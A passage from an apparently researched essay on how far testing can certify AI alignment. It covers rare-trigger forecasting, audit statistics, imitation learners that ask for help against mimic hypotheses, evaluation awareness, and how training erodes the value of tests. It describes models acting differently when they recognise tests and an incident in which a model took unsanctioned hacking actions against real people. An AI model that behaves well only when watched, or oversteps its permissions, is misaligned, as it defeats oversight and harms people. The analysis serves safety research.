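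A second experiment is more directly about goals. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (standing instructions such as "you are a medical assistant") and multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer under any of the prompts. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. Their method lost much of its advantage in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18.

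The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't address the snow problem. It also assumes that the extreme values continue the trend of the ten highest observed ones. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, likens this extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Such a prediction can fail because many lakes have a layer in summer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the trend in extreme values could also change abruptly beyond the observed range.

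A system with a sharp trigger, which behaves perfectly until it sees one particular phrase, has the same elicitation probabilities as an aligned system on every other query, so it gets the same forecast. The method works for failures that become gradually more likely as queries get worse. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer who goes from thousands of tests to billions of uses has to extrapolate over six.

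### What 10 to 50 cases can certify

Many evaluations are far smaller than any of these. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that AI product developers often test on 10 to 50 cases, choosing each case after seeing the earlier results and stopping when they feel they have seen enough. If the cases are random and all of them pass, the sampling rule gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26% for 10 cases and below 6% for 50. Choosing the cases and the stopping point along the way also makes ordinary significance tests invalid. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every case will eventually get a "significant" result even from a sound system.

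Zhou and colleagues use a betting procedure instead of a p-value. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a set threshold. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system scores below the threshold there.

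Suppose the threshold is 80% accuracy and the auditor bets that the system's accuracy on a group is 50%. A wrong answer is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely under the auditor's guess as at the threshold, so it multiplies the stake by 2.5. A right answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The stake stays the same on average if the system is 80% accurate on the group, and tends to shrink if it is more accurate. For a system without failure modes, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, however the auditor chooses groups and whenever they stop. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to reach that level. If the system is right half the time on a group, the auditor typically needs about 15 cases to reach it.

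A few dozen cases can establish that a system has a failure mode. In a simulation with science questions, 15 to 25 cases were enough for an auditor who already knew where the weakness was. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to draw most of its cases from the ones where the model was weak.

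Passing an audit establishes much less. Here the auditor tries to reject the hypothesis that their own search will find a failure mode within a fixed budget of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at rejecting it before the budget runs out. After that, the auditor bets that the system's accuracy is above the threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the auditor bets on 90%, the system must give 26 right answers in a row to multiply the auditor's stake by 20. With a budget of 25 cases, the audit therefore takes at least about 50 cases in total.

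Even a valid pass applies only to that auditor's search. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. A pass rules out failure modes only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find any that exist, and only in the limit of an unlimited budget.

The definition does not cover rare triggers. A trigger that makes a system fail on one input in a thousand can lower the average score of a group containing 5% of all inputs by at most two percentage points. If the group's average score would otherwise be 95%, it is still at least 93%, so even a perfect auditor would be right to pass the system at a threshold of 80%.

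## How many queries are needed if each mimic misbehaves at a different moment?

Random tests before deployment will probably miss a trigger that turns up once in a billion situations. A system that reaches the trigger after deployment could still stop and ask a human what to do, but it needs some way to recognise when to do so, such as disagreement among hypotheses.

Suppose a learner imitates a human demonstrator and keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that fits the record so far. A mimic hypothesis is a program with its own goal that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until some trigger, then predicts something disastrous that would serve that goal. At the trigger it disagrees with the true hypothesis, so a learner that compares the two before acting can ask the demonstrator and discard whichever was wrong. The learner doesn't have to find any trigger in advance, but it may have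 to ask very often if each mimic has a different trigger.

### Learners that may never guess

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either predict correctly or say "I don't know", in which case it learns the right answer. An adversary, not the learner, picks the inputs. The simplest such learner predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. The answer it gets after each "I don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

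One of their examples is a bar where one regular customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The learner has to predict whether tonight's group will fight. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

Even an easy goal space can require the maximum of N − 1 tests when the tester doesn't choose the inputs. Suppose an agent will break a rule for one of a million possible prices. A tester who picks the offers can find that price in 20 tests. If the offers instead arrive as $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the agent keeps to the rule, each test rules out only one price and the tester needs 999,999 tests.

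A learner that is allowed to guess does far better, since a majority vote makes at most log₂ N mistakes. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) describes a result by Joshi and colleagues for a learner that sees one acceptable answer in each situation but is never told whether its own answer was acceptable. With N possible reward functions, this learner can also make at most log₂ N mistakes.

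*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, analyzes the cases between these extremes. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It predicts what the majority of the remaining hypotheses predict if fewer than 1,000 disagree with that majority, and otherwise asks for the answer. Each question then removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and from then on the learner asks whenever they disagree, for a total of at most 2,000 questions. With N hypotheses and k allowed mistakes, the limit is (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) questions.

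| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Balsubramani (2015) argues in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that a few mistakes would be acceptable in most applications if they allowed so many fewer questions. That is reasonable if no mistake is much worse than the others, but when the hypotheses include mimics, the learner's single mistake may be disastrous.

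Noise does not change the number of queries much. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) let the hypotheses predict probabilities and require the learner's own probabilities to be nearly right whenever it makes a prediction. For a fixed accuracy and failure probability, the learner needs at most on the order of N·log N queries. They add that this worst case arises only if, at each step, a single hypothesis differs from the weighted average of them all. Mimics with separate triggers meet this condition.

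### An imitator that asks for help

In 2021 Michael Cohen published *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about a learner of this kind. The inner alignment problem is that a process which selects good predictors may select one that has its own goal and predicts well only in order to be selected. The paper behind the post is by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator acts in a world that never restarts, so it can't practise on disasters. At each step it does the following:

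1. It weights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the demonstrator's own past actions.
2. It ranks them and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the total weight of the hypotheses ranked at or above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these top hypotheses gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and hands the decision to the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over.

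Suppose one of the two top hypotheses gives the demonstrator a 90% chance of going left and a 10% chance of going right, while the other gives 70% and 30%. The imitator then goes left with probability 70%, right with probability 10%, and asks with probability 20%. If one hypothesis gives left a 100% chance and the other gives right a 100% chance, the imitator always asks.

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

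|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The true hypothesis stays among the top ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. The limit therefore grows as the fourth power of 1/w.

A limit on the sum of the cubes of θ, the chance of asking at each step, still allows any number of questions. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop for good. If all the hypotheses are deterministic, θ is either 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of questions. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, two actions and α = w/100, the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹ questions, whereas a learner that asked whenever any remaining hypotheses disagreed would need at most 999.

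The imitator does much better than this limit suggests. In a toy example, it learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator's taste. It queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, roughly three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, and no client quit. With equal priors, the theorem's limit for that example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries. But none of those hypotheses was a mimic that behaves well until a particular moment and then misbehaves.

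The paper also proves that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Both this result and the limit on questions assume that the set of hypotheses includes the true one.

### A different mimic for every decision

In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which no learner could do well. The learner faces N decisions and has N equally likely hypotheses, one true and the rest mimics. All the mimics predict the same disastrous action on one of the decisions, but nobody knows which one. On each of the other decisions, a different mimic predicts the wrong action and the rest agree with the true hypothesis.

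Every decision therefore looks the same to the learner, with one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others. That hypothesis is a mimic in every decision but one, when it is the true hypothesis. A learner that always followed the majority would make only one mistake in N decisions, well within the log₂ N limit, but that mistake would be the disaster. To avoid it, the learner has to ask almost every time. Since w is 1/N, the number of questions grows as 1/w.

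Christiano guessed that w is probably below one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁴, because a complete description of a human demonstrator would be so long. Asking 1/w questions would then be infeasible. Cohen agreed that no learner could do better in this case and that his own limit was worse. But he thought it was a preposterous picture of how learning starts, because most wrong hypotheses make mistakes straight away. Any observation of the demonstrator would probably rule out at least half of the wrong hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth. While this continued, the number of questions would grow with log(1/w). The learner would reach Christiano's case only once all the remaining rivals could predict correctly but made mistakes deliberately.

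The paper suggests a similar remedy of watching the demonstrator for a while before acting. This raises the true hypothesis's weight quickly if the early observations split the hypotheses evenly, but hardly at all if the wrong ones are ruled out one at a time.

### Kosoy's algorithm

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy replied with a learner whose number of questions depends on how much prior probability the mimics have compared with the truth. She assumed two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. The learner must know a lower limit, w, on the prior probability of the true hypothesis and an upper limit, m, on the total for all the mimics (Kosoy wrote δ and ε). It first discards every hypothesis with a prior below w.

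Let A be the total prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict the first action, and B the total for the second. At each decision, the learner follows three rules:

1. If A > B + m, or if B is zero, take the first action.
2. If B > A + m, or if A is zero, take the second action.
3. Otherwise, ask the demonstrator and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong action.

For example, let m be 0.1. If A is 0.5 and B is 0.3, the learner takes the first action. Even if all the mimics supported that action, the honest hypotheses supporting it would still have 0.4 against 0.3, so the mimics can't have changed the result. If A is 0.35, they might have, so the learner asks.

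To bound the number of questions, let S be A + B, the total prior probability of the survivors. The learner asks only when A and B differ by at most m, so the larger of them is at most (S + m)/2. The answer eliminates one side, so at most that much survives. Each question therefore at least halves the amount by which S exceeds m. S starts at no more than 1, so after log₂(1/m) questions, rounded up, it is at most 2m.

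From then on it is easier to count hypotheses. Each survivor has a prior of at least w, so there are at most 2m/w of them. The learner asks only when both sides have some support, which means that every question removes at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis always stays, so fewer than 2m/w questions remain. The total is at most about

log₂(1/m) + 2m/w,

or O(log(1/m) + m/w).

Suppose m is one in a million and w is one in a billion, so m/w is 1,000. The limit is about 20 + 2,000 questions. A learner that asked whenever any survivors disagreed might need nearly a billion, since there could be that many hypotheses with a prior of at least w. If m and w are both a trillion times smaller, the ratio stays the same and the limit rises by only 40 questions.

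If m/w is 2¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions, which would take 80 trillion years to ask at a billion a second. A system that made a billion decisions a day for a thousand years would make fewer than 2⁴⁹, so the learner could ask at every decision without reaching the limit, leaving the demonstrator to make all of them.

No rule can remove the dependence on m/w in the worst case. In Christiano's example, m/w is N − 1 and the learner needs about N questions, which is within a factor of about two of the limit.

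Christiano accepted that the algorithm settled how many questions a Bayesian learner needs for a deterministic human. For a human who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow as the square of m/w, because a mimic could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting an outright wrong action. Nobody in the discussion proved this. Cohen warned that such shifts might be a problem, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum.

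Kosoy's learner can be wrong without asking if an honest majority is also wrong. She assumed that any vote without mimics is safe. But she also pointed out that assumptions of this kind can fail, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, following one sensible plan for the first half of an operation and another for the second half may be worse than following either plan throughout.

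### How large is m/w?

The ratio m/w depends on the prior. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability. If the shortest mimic is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, that mimic alone has 2¹⁰⁰ times the true hypothesis's prior probability. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that m/w is at least that large.

Cohen thought that the true hypothesis was more likely to be the shorter one. A mimic has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when and how to misbehave. The first part is a hypothesis in its own right, and it seems that it must be simpler than the whole mimic.

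Christiano replied that part of a program, written out in full, can be longer than the whole program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Humans are compressible, so a program that first derives a model of the demonstrator could be shorter than the model. A mimic might contain such a program in the form of a general reasoner. One could try to use the same reasoner without the mimic's goal, but Christiano said that this step was the hard part of the problem. If it always worked, the learner could use the simplest hypothesis and would never have to ask. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he studied the problem in case it was wrong.

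Christiano also pointed out that a small difference in length makes the ratio huge. For hypotheses a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits is one part in ten billion. He would be surprised if the shortest honest and dishonest hypotheses were that close in length, unless a system's skills and values were very cleanly separated.

Evan Hubinger, another participant, offered a toy model for why the mimic might be shorter. He compared two planners that are identical except for the goal they maximise, so the difference in their lengths is about the difference in the lengths of their goals. The honest planner has to contain the whole intended goal, which may be long. The mimic can have almost any goal, however short, because a planner that understands its situation will behave well in training whatever goal it pursues later. The model assumes that both kinds of planner can use the same planning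 machinery and that training favours short descriptions.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives some weight to the argument that far more goals would lead a system to behave well in training for strategic reasons than would not. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which they generally don't. Their objection matters here because m is the mimics' total probability, not their number. A million mimics with a prior of one in a trillion each add as much to m as one mimic with a prior of one in a million.

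The number of questions depends on how many separate mimics there are. Cohen observed that one question is enough to rule out a mimic even if it has a thousand times the weight of the truth. Christiano answered that if one mimic is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there must be about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are also shorter, since one can add bits to it. If the extra bits are meaningless, the variants always predict the same actions, so one question rules them all out. But the extra bits could also specify when to misbehave, and each variant might then need its own question.

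Cohen doubted that mimics would spread out like this. Some moments offer far more influence over the world than others, so mimics that choose strategically should often choose the same moment, and a single query would eliminate all the mimics that chose it. Spreading out would wear down the demonstrator's patience, which would help the mimics that waited, but those that went first would gain nothing, so no mimic has a reason to go first.

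Christiano argued that competition would lead the mimics to misbehave at different moments anyway. A mimic can exploit a moment only if the learner doesn't query the demonstrator then, and a competent mimic would make a wrong prediction very rarely. Suppose the demonstrator will answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent mimics. If the learner didn't ask at one of the billion best opportunities to misbehave, some mimic should have taken it. The learner must therefore expect to lose at least as much as it would from misbehavior at the billionth-best opportunity.

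Cohen answered that the learner asks whenever a hypothesis with enough weight disagrees, not at moments chosen in advance, so a mimic can't misbehave at a moment when the learner happens not to be asking. This seems right as long as the true hypothesis stays in the comparison and the demonstrator answers every time. The mimics then can't cause a disaster, but they can still make the learner ask constantly, and it is unproven whether they would cluster enough to prevent that. When Christiano said the step needed a formal treatment, Cohen agreed, but thought it might come down to translating his argument into mathematics and calling it an assumption.

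Kosoy suggested reducing the ratio m/w by changing the prior. Any hypothesis about the world must include a description of where in the world the learner's data come from. A mimic can use fewer bits for this part, because "at a moment worth attacking" is a short description of the learner's position. Kosoy's prior lets every hypothesis use many bits for this part with little penalty, so a mimic gains little by keeping it short. Christiano worried that any prior people write down will have some other weakness that a mimic can exploit, though he granted that the prior only has to be good enough to keep m/w manageable.

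### Comparing hypotheses inside one network

These learners compare many hypotheses at every decision, but ordinary training produces one network. Christiano expected that an efficient system would run a single hypothesis most of the time, and that Kosoy's method could multiply the computation needed for each decision by m/w. A ratio of 1,000 would require a lot of computation and a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ an impossible amount, even if the demonstrator could answer unlimited queries.

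Kosoy thought a system could keep a few plausible hypotheses instead of all of them. Developers might train a population of networks from different random starting points. They could also train a rival network to make the opposite prediction, and treat the original prediction as doubtful if the rival fits the past data nearly as easily. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that there is evidence that this tendency grows as networks get larger. If every network in the population has the same trigger for misbehaving, they all agree when it appears, so the learner makes no query. Cohen accepted this and said his solution was only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

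### Later results on asking for help

Later researchers have tried to guarantee safety without listing hypotheses and giving each a prior. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor at each step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the actions it takes, which is its chance of never causing a catastrophe. It doesn't observe the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

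*Local generalisation* is the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation. Formally, using the action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two. If L is 10 and the situations are 0.001 apart, the chance changes by at most one percentage point.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Ruling out that outcome also requires limiting the set of policies that the mentor might have. It is sufficient for the set to have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For N policies, this dimension is at most log₂ N.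 If it is finite, the agent's rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

A set of policies that each make one exception, at a different input, has a Littlestone dimension of only 1, so it easily meets the learnability condition. The agent can handle these exceptions under the assumption of local generalisation. If it has already asked about a very similar situation, the usual action can't be disastrous at the exception, and if it hasn't, it can ask. But the assumption excludes sharp triggers, where a tiny change in the situation makes a safe action catastrophic. One could describe situations so that the trigger is far from everything else, and the agent doesn't need to know which description makes the assumption true. But such a description must exist, and the set of policies must remain learnable.

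Querying also requires someone competent to answer. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. A learner that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from anything familiar, no learner can safely find out when acting is better than doing nothing. Plaut's cautious learner succeeds when the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. However, the bound on its losses grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, so the guarantee is most useful when that number is small.

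Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to a Bayesian agent with a prior over all computable environments. The agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, and it hands control to a mentor whenever the best plan it can find has too low an expected value. They proved that the agent eventually does about as well on average as its best mentor. They also proved that, for any given event with a short enough description, the agent's own planning doesn't cause the event before a mentor has. A disaster that takes many bits to describe can fall outside this guarantee, and the guarantee no longer covers a disaster once a mentor has caused it.

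No computer can run that agent exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when a learned approximation would still hand over control at the right times. If the approximation's predicted probabilities are off by at most b for any course of events, its estimate of a plan's value is off by at most (L + 1)·b, apart from any planning error. With L = 99 and b = 0.001, this bound is 0.1. An approximate agent that raises its threshold for handing over by this bound hands over whenever the exact agent would, and sometimes when it doesn't need to. An agent that takes a possible disaster more seriously has a larger L, so its predictions must be more accurate to keep unnecessary requests for help rare.

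## What happens when the system, or its training, adapts to the tests?

A test is informative about deployment only if the system would act the same way when nobody was testing it. Consider the goal hypothesis "behave well whenever the situation looks like a test". Its trigger is any situation without signs of testing. Unlike level 4,817 in the coin game, this trigger is common, and it may be present for most of the time the system is in use. But the tester removes it by running tests that show those signs, so the hypothesis's exposure rate p is zero on such tests, and a million of them eliminate it no better than one does.

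A system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs that somebody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro counts dependence on anything correlated with the test setting, such as the formatting of prompts. A system that has merely come to rely on a feature that all the tests share therefore qualifies, even if it suspects nothing.

### A theorem about recognisable tests

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

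1. The tester observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
2. The goal space includes hypotheses under which behaviour depends on signs of testing.
3. Two hypotheses in the goal space predict the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

According to the theorem, no behavioural test in that setting can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof uses the probability of a transcript, which is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's replies, averaged over the signs that the system might see. Each reply has the same probability under both hypotheses, so each transcript does too.

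Nearly all of this conclusion is already in the third assumption, which is that two rows of the table agree in every column the tester can fill in. The second assumption matters when the tester adds more tests, because a hypothesis in which the system's behavior depends on signs of testing can agree with the aligned one on every new test that carries those signs. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and it doesn't address how likely training is to produce such a goal.

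He uses a simulation to show how large a difference in behavior tests can miss. An agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid that contains fatal lava, and in all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has visible guardrails. The first agent avoids the lava everywhere. The second takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, where only half the layouts had guardrails, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381%, so the second agent must have failed on nearly every layout without guardrails.

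Santos-Grueiro also built a switch like this into Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. He fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples to output the label REFUSE when its system prompt announced an evaluation and COMPLY when it announced deployment. The labels stood in for two policies, so the model never had to produce anything harmful. With the exact system prompts from training, it gave the intended label for every new user prompt. In 2,880 cases with reworded system prompts, it gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time and neither label two-thirds of the time.

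Nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Of the 1,440 cases with a reworded deployment prompt, 501 produced REFUSE and one produced COMPLY. A tester who knew the gist of the deployment prompt but not its exact wording would almost never have seen the deployment policy.

Some people expect training to favour simple goals and therefore to avoid this kind of conditional behaviour. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning produced it from very little data. This reply is weak because his training examples directly rewarded the switch in behaviour. His result shows that a language model can learn such a policy, but not that training would produce one unless it was designed to.

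### How far can behaviour differ between tests and deployment?

Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound that doesn't depend on what the system's goal is. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's inputs carry about whether it is in a test or in deployment. A perfect sign carries ln 2 nats, or about 0.69. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behaviour. If tests and deployment are equally likely, then

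V ≤ √(2I).

The system's actions can depend on the setting only through its inputs, so they can't carry more information about the setting than the inputs do. If the system acted very differently in the two settings, its actions would carry a lot of information about the setting, because an observer could work out the setting from them.

If a sign lets the system guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is in a test or deployment, I is about 0.005 and the bound is about √0.01, or 0.1. A system that misbehaves in 1% of tests could then misbehave in at most about 11% of real cases. The bound can't be much tighter, because a system that misbehaves whenever it guesses "deployment" would do so in 45% of tests and 55% of real cases, a difference of 0.1. If the system can guess correctly 90% of the time, I is about 0.37 and the bound is 0.86, which rules out very little.

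If the tests are indistinguishable from deployment, I is zero and the system behaves the same way in both. The 3/n rule for ordinary sampling then applies again.

Getting I close to zero isn't quite enough. Suppose that one deployment situation in 1,000 contains a sign that never appears in a test, such as a bank payment that really clears. I is then only about 0.00035, and the bound on V is 0.026. A mimic that misbehaves only when it detects that sign stays well within the bound and passes every test. At a billion queries a day, it would misbehave a million times daily. To guarantee from the bound alone that the difference stays below one in a million, a developer would have to get I below 5 × 10⁻¹³.

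### How well do current models recognise tests?

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

That figure alone doesn't determine I. A model that classified every setting as a test would score just as high without having any information about its setting. Determining I also requires knowing how much more often the model classifies a setting as a test when it is one than when it isn't. In an early comparison, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* (June 2025), nine models had to identify which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83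 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models also classified too many transcripts as tests.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a newer study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI ran six models on a test of whether they respect warnings, and matched the test cases with similar anonymised cases from real use of the company's coding tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so the two rates differed by at least 33.5 percentage points for every model. Mentioning an evaluation is a kind of behaviour, so Santos-Grueiro's bound applies to it. Under that bound, a difference of 0.335 requires I to be at least 0.056, eleven times the value in the example above.

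The true figure may be much higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined both stated and unstated recognition in six open-weight models. A simple reading of the models' activations separated benchmark questions from real chats with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that separation may come from differences in style between the two sources. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the activation reading barely predicted which answers did. UK AISI also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a test is even weaker evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

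### Does recognition change behaviour?

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas a mimic would behave better in tests. The models' behavior seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which calls for ignoring such text.

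The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and Infobae reports that the researchers were cautious about their sample of six models. Even so, the result means that a failed test can mislead as well as a passed one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the scores still had some value. A test may therefore rank models correctly while giving the wrong failure rate for each.

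Other experiments keep the task the same and change only the cues that it is a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models whether to start a war in each of 32 scenarios. Each model answered each question ten times with a sentence presenting it as an alignment test and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments. The sentence changed how willing the models were to go to war and how much weight they gave to different considerations. A tester who inferred the models' goals from their choices would have inferred different goals in the two conditions.

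The wording of a sentence that tells a model whether it is being evaluated can matter a great deal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model with a planted marker, a harmless behaviour linked to evaluation. The marker appeared more often when the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, and almost never when the prompt stated that it was not. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the rest of the prompt may have outweighed the statement.

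There is also evidence of a more worrying pattern, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its remarks about being tested. The model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it. The alteration could have affected more than its recognition of tests, but the result is what one would expect if that recognition had been improving its behaviour.

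The size of the effect is unclear for the newest models. Anthropic scored 43% of its audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 as showing that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum author cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't say whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

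A model can also do harm because it treats reality as a test. In 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 incident* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

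Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a system that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody involved is real would still be dangerous if it were often wrong about that. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

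### What is a passed test worth?

Tests can lose their value even if the system never recognises that it is being tested, because developers also respond to the results. Suppose a training method has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system, and the developer has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. The odds of alignment start at 1 to 9, and each independent pass multiplies them by nine, because an aligned system is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. One pass raises the probability of alignment to 50%, two to 90% and three to about 99%.

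This count is also logarithmic, so a prior nine times less favourable requires only one more pass. But the count assumes that a misaligned system that has passed two tests still has only a 10% chance of passing the third, whereas a mimic always passes. If the 10% of misaligned systems that pass are all mimics, and aligned systems that pass once always pass, the first test raises the probability that the system is aligned to 50% and later tests leave it there. If mimics make up only 1% of misaligned systems, no number of passes can raise that probability above about 92%.

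Now suppose the developer penalises the system during training whenever it fails the test, so that training changes the weights until it passes. A small change may be enough to make a misaligned system pass, while making it aligned may take a much larger one. Training is then likely to find the small change, after which the penalty disappears and there is no further pressure to change. Nearly every system ends up passing, whatever its goal, so a pass barely raises the probability of alignment above 10%. How much it rises depends on how easy the test is to pass for the wrong reasons.

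A developer can instead keep the test out of training, discard any system that fails, and start again with a different method. If each method has an independent 10% chance of working, a system that passes is still aligned with probability 50%. Since 18% of systems pass, the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that does.

However, the methods may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. A system that passes on the first attempt again has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each earlier failure is evidence that none of the methods works, and it divides the odds of alignment by nine. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance that the system is aligned is 10%, and if it comes on the third, about 1%. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the failures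 of the discarded systems, which are most of the evidence.

Keeping alignment tests out of training also doesn't stop a system from learning about tests in general. OpenAI found that as capabilities training went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, which it calls *metagaming*. This reasoning increased in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

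### Realistic tests and live traffic

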